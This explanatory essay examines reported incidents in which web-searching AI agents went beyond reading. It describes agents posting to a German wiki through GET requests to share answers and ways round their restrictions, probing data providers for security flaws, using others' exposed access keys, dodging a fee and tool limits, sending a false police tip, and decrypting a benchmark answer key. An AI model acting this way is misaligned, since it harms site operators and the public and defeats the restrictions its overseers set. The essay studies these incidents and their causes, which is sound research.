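OpenAI's WebGPT was an early language model that could search the web. It answered questions using a text-only browser, and could do little more than send queries to Bing and follow existing links. In the 2021 paper describing it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues considered what might happen if a model like this could also fill in forms. It might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. They expected reinforcement learning to strengthen this behavior if the model discovered it, even if the people who demonstrated the task had never done it.

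Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because its browser allowed so few actions and the model wasn't capable enough to get around its limits. Neither reason holds for many current systems. Agents can now run code and submit forms in full browsers. The OpenAI agents described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* had a terminal, could install software, and seem to have obtained disposable email addresses.

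Those agents came close to doing what the 2021 warning described. In May 2026, while doing timed web-retrieval tasks, they discovered that they could write to DSEWiki, a small German-language programming wiki. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They posted to the wiki using GET requests, which are meant only to retrieve pages. By collusion.wiki's count, the agents made about 18,000 posts, in which they saved answers, shared them and passed on ways around their restrictions.

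These agents were after information, and they changed a public website to get it more easily. Unlike the imagined Wikipedia editor, they used the wiki as a shared notebook, not as a fake source to convince a reader. Their posts still affected the site, whose administrator began deleting the pages while the agents kept posting. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing publicly for weeks. Investigators later found more than ten other sites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication, which *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes as falling short of hacking.

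### When ordinary research fails

Some agents tried to hack sites to look things up. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security problems. Agents had used the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. On March 6, 2026, an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, then built a more elaborate workaround. In May and June, agents on three other retrieval tasks probed the data providers for security flaws after normal methods had failed.

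Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder examples from the company's own models. In one, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Each shortened link created a new entry in someone else's database, and the operator of one such service contacted Anthropic about the links.

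Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that OpenAI's agents had searched the web for access keys that people had left exposed, and had used the keys to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

In all the cases in this table, the systems appear to have been after information.

| Where | What they wanted | Step beyond reading | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, Data USA, Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | data for search tasks | tried to exploit security flaws | no sign of success in the public records |
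| US Department of Education | school statistics | one basic hacking attempt among more than 200,000 requests | failed |
| Library and Archives Canada | divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 attacks among 899 requests | apparently failed |
| FBI crime-statistics site | crime statistics | used other people's access keys | got data |
| State agency database | data that normally costs a fee | avoided the fee | Anthropic calls the impact minimal |
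| Link-shortening services | pages beyond the fetch tool's limits | created links | Anthropic calls the impact minimal |

Cable and colleagues found no instance in which agents obtained non-public data from the American and Canadian sites, but their records are incomplete, so they can't rule out successful attempts by other routes. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI, but don't confidently attribute the Canadian ones to any company. On the day they published their first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

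Most of the data the agents sought in these cases was already public or for sale. Their questions were innocent, but that did little to keep them from using improper methods. A person with the same question might have given up, paid the fee or written to the office.

In another of Anthropic's cases, which is harder to classify, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a university's server. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the agents in these incidents had been given problems that involved finding things online, which would group this case with the others. But it says the same of the false police tip, which doesn't fit that description.

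### The false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to submit a tip about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The site gave no description of the perpetrator, and the model had seen nobody.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model was giving false information rather than looking for information, so the incident isn't a case in which a model seeking information went beyond that, although news reports often list it with such cases. The same is true of another model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

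The tip does show how a list of forbidden actions can fail. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A tip destroys nothing, since it only adds a message. The flood-risk system's records request is also a form that only adds a message, so the same instructions would have allowed it.

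The tip had little practical effect because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police still objected to it because murder cases involve grieving families. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

### An experiment on people who hadn't agreed

People also overstep while trying to learn something, sometimes by using AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to know how persuasive language models are in a real debate. The members didn't know they were taking part. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Others were tailored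 to the reader's age, gender and politics, which a second model guessed from the reader's earlier posts. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, many members protested, and the researchers decided not to publish it.

A rule that permits any action taken for information would have allowed this experiment, because the researchers acted to find something out, even though they did so by trying to change what people believed. Humans designed the experiment, chose the forum and posted the comments, so it isn't evidence that an AI system would start one like it.

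### How many runs went normally

Nobody has published how often an agent goes beyond reading when its ordinary research fails, which is the most important number here. Several published numbers look similar but measure something else.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the most runs. After finding four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious, or about one in 2.3 million of the transcripts reviewed.

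That is reassuring about severe incidents, but it isn't a rate for information-seeking. All four happened in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, and the review was looking for serious break-ins. When Anthropic looked for milder behaviour, it found the fee, the shortened links and the police tip. Rijo points out that the report on those cases doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

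The rate was far higher in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Although the goal was to retrieve information, the task was a hacking challenge, and the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave if asked to look up school statistics.

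In actual searches on BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 reached an answer in an unintended way on 11 of the 1,266 questions (0.87%) when several agents worked together. With a single agent, the rate was 0.24%. In nine of the 11 cases, the agents came across an answer that had leaked onto the web. In the other two, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. None of this required changing anything on another person's site, so even this rate measures a different kind of overstepping.

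The public evidence about OpenAI's agents consists of posts, scans and requests, and doesn't include the total number of runs. The 18,000 wiki posts might come from a small share of a huge number of runs or from most of a smaller number. The 13 Canadian attacks make up 1.4% of the 899 requests, but that isn't a failure rate, because a single agent may have sent many of those requests. Outside researchers found these cases because the agents had left traces on public services. An agent that reached a locked page and reported that it couldn't find the answer would have left no such traces.

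The harm to others is just as uncertain. The reports give the number of requests and posts, but not the hours site administrators spent dealing with them. It is also unknown how many lasting pages AI searches have created and how much people's queries have revealed about them.

### Curiosity, pressure or mistake

The Education Department requests look much more focused than the theoretical argument about knowledge-seeking agents would predict. In that argument, a system oversteps because it wants to know more, so one would expect it to keep searching after finding its answer, or to turn to whatever was most informative. More than 10,000 of the requests, which went to a national database of schools, carried a similar tag, and 99.6% of those used some combination of year, measure and state, as the test question required.

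Pressure to finish the task explains more of this behaviour. At the three data providers, the agents turned to hacking only after ordinary methods had failed. Anthropic says most of the behaviours in its October report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. On the wiki, agents even tried to predict their next questions, which is useful for doing well on a series of questions but not for answering the current one.

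The same agents also investigated their own environment. They shared what they learned as ways around their restrictions, so the pressure to get answers is enough to explain their behavior without assuming curiosity.

The pressure may come from training. Cable and colleagues see possible simple lookups in the scanning service's records in November 2025, workarounds by March and attempted hacks by May. They say this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but doesn't prove it. The November evidence is weaker, and the later agents may simply have been more capable models. If training is the cause, the behaviour would have arisen much as Nakano and colleagues feared. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

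Some of the other cases were simply mistakes. The agents whose searches became shopping pages had no reason to expect that, and the police tip looks like a bad choice of example task. Shortly before the hacking attempt on the Education Department's site, agents sent it a series of odd state codes, including zero and minus one. They may have been testing for a weakness or just guessing.

The two runs in which Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer key fit either of the first two explanations. The model had searched for a long time without success, and the answer in the key was both true and the one that would be marked correct. Anthropic didn't consider this an alignment failure, because it had told the model to find the answer and hadn't limited how it could do so.

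An experiment could test whether agents bypass barriers out of curiosity or because of pressure to score well. Researchers could give agents questions whose answers lie behind a barrier on a test site, and train some of them with full credit for correctly reporting that they couldn't get the answer. With that training, an agent driven by the score should stop at the barrier and report it, while one driven by curiosity would still have a reason to try to get past it. If pressure is the main cause, developers could fix the problem fairly easily by no longer treating every unanswered question as a failure.
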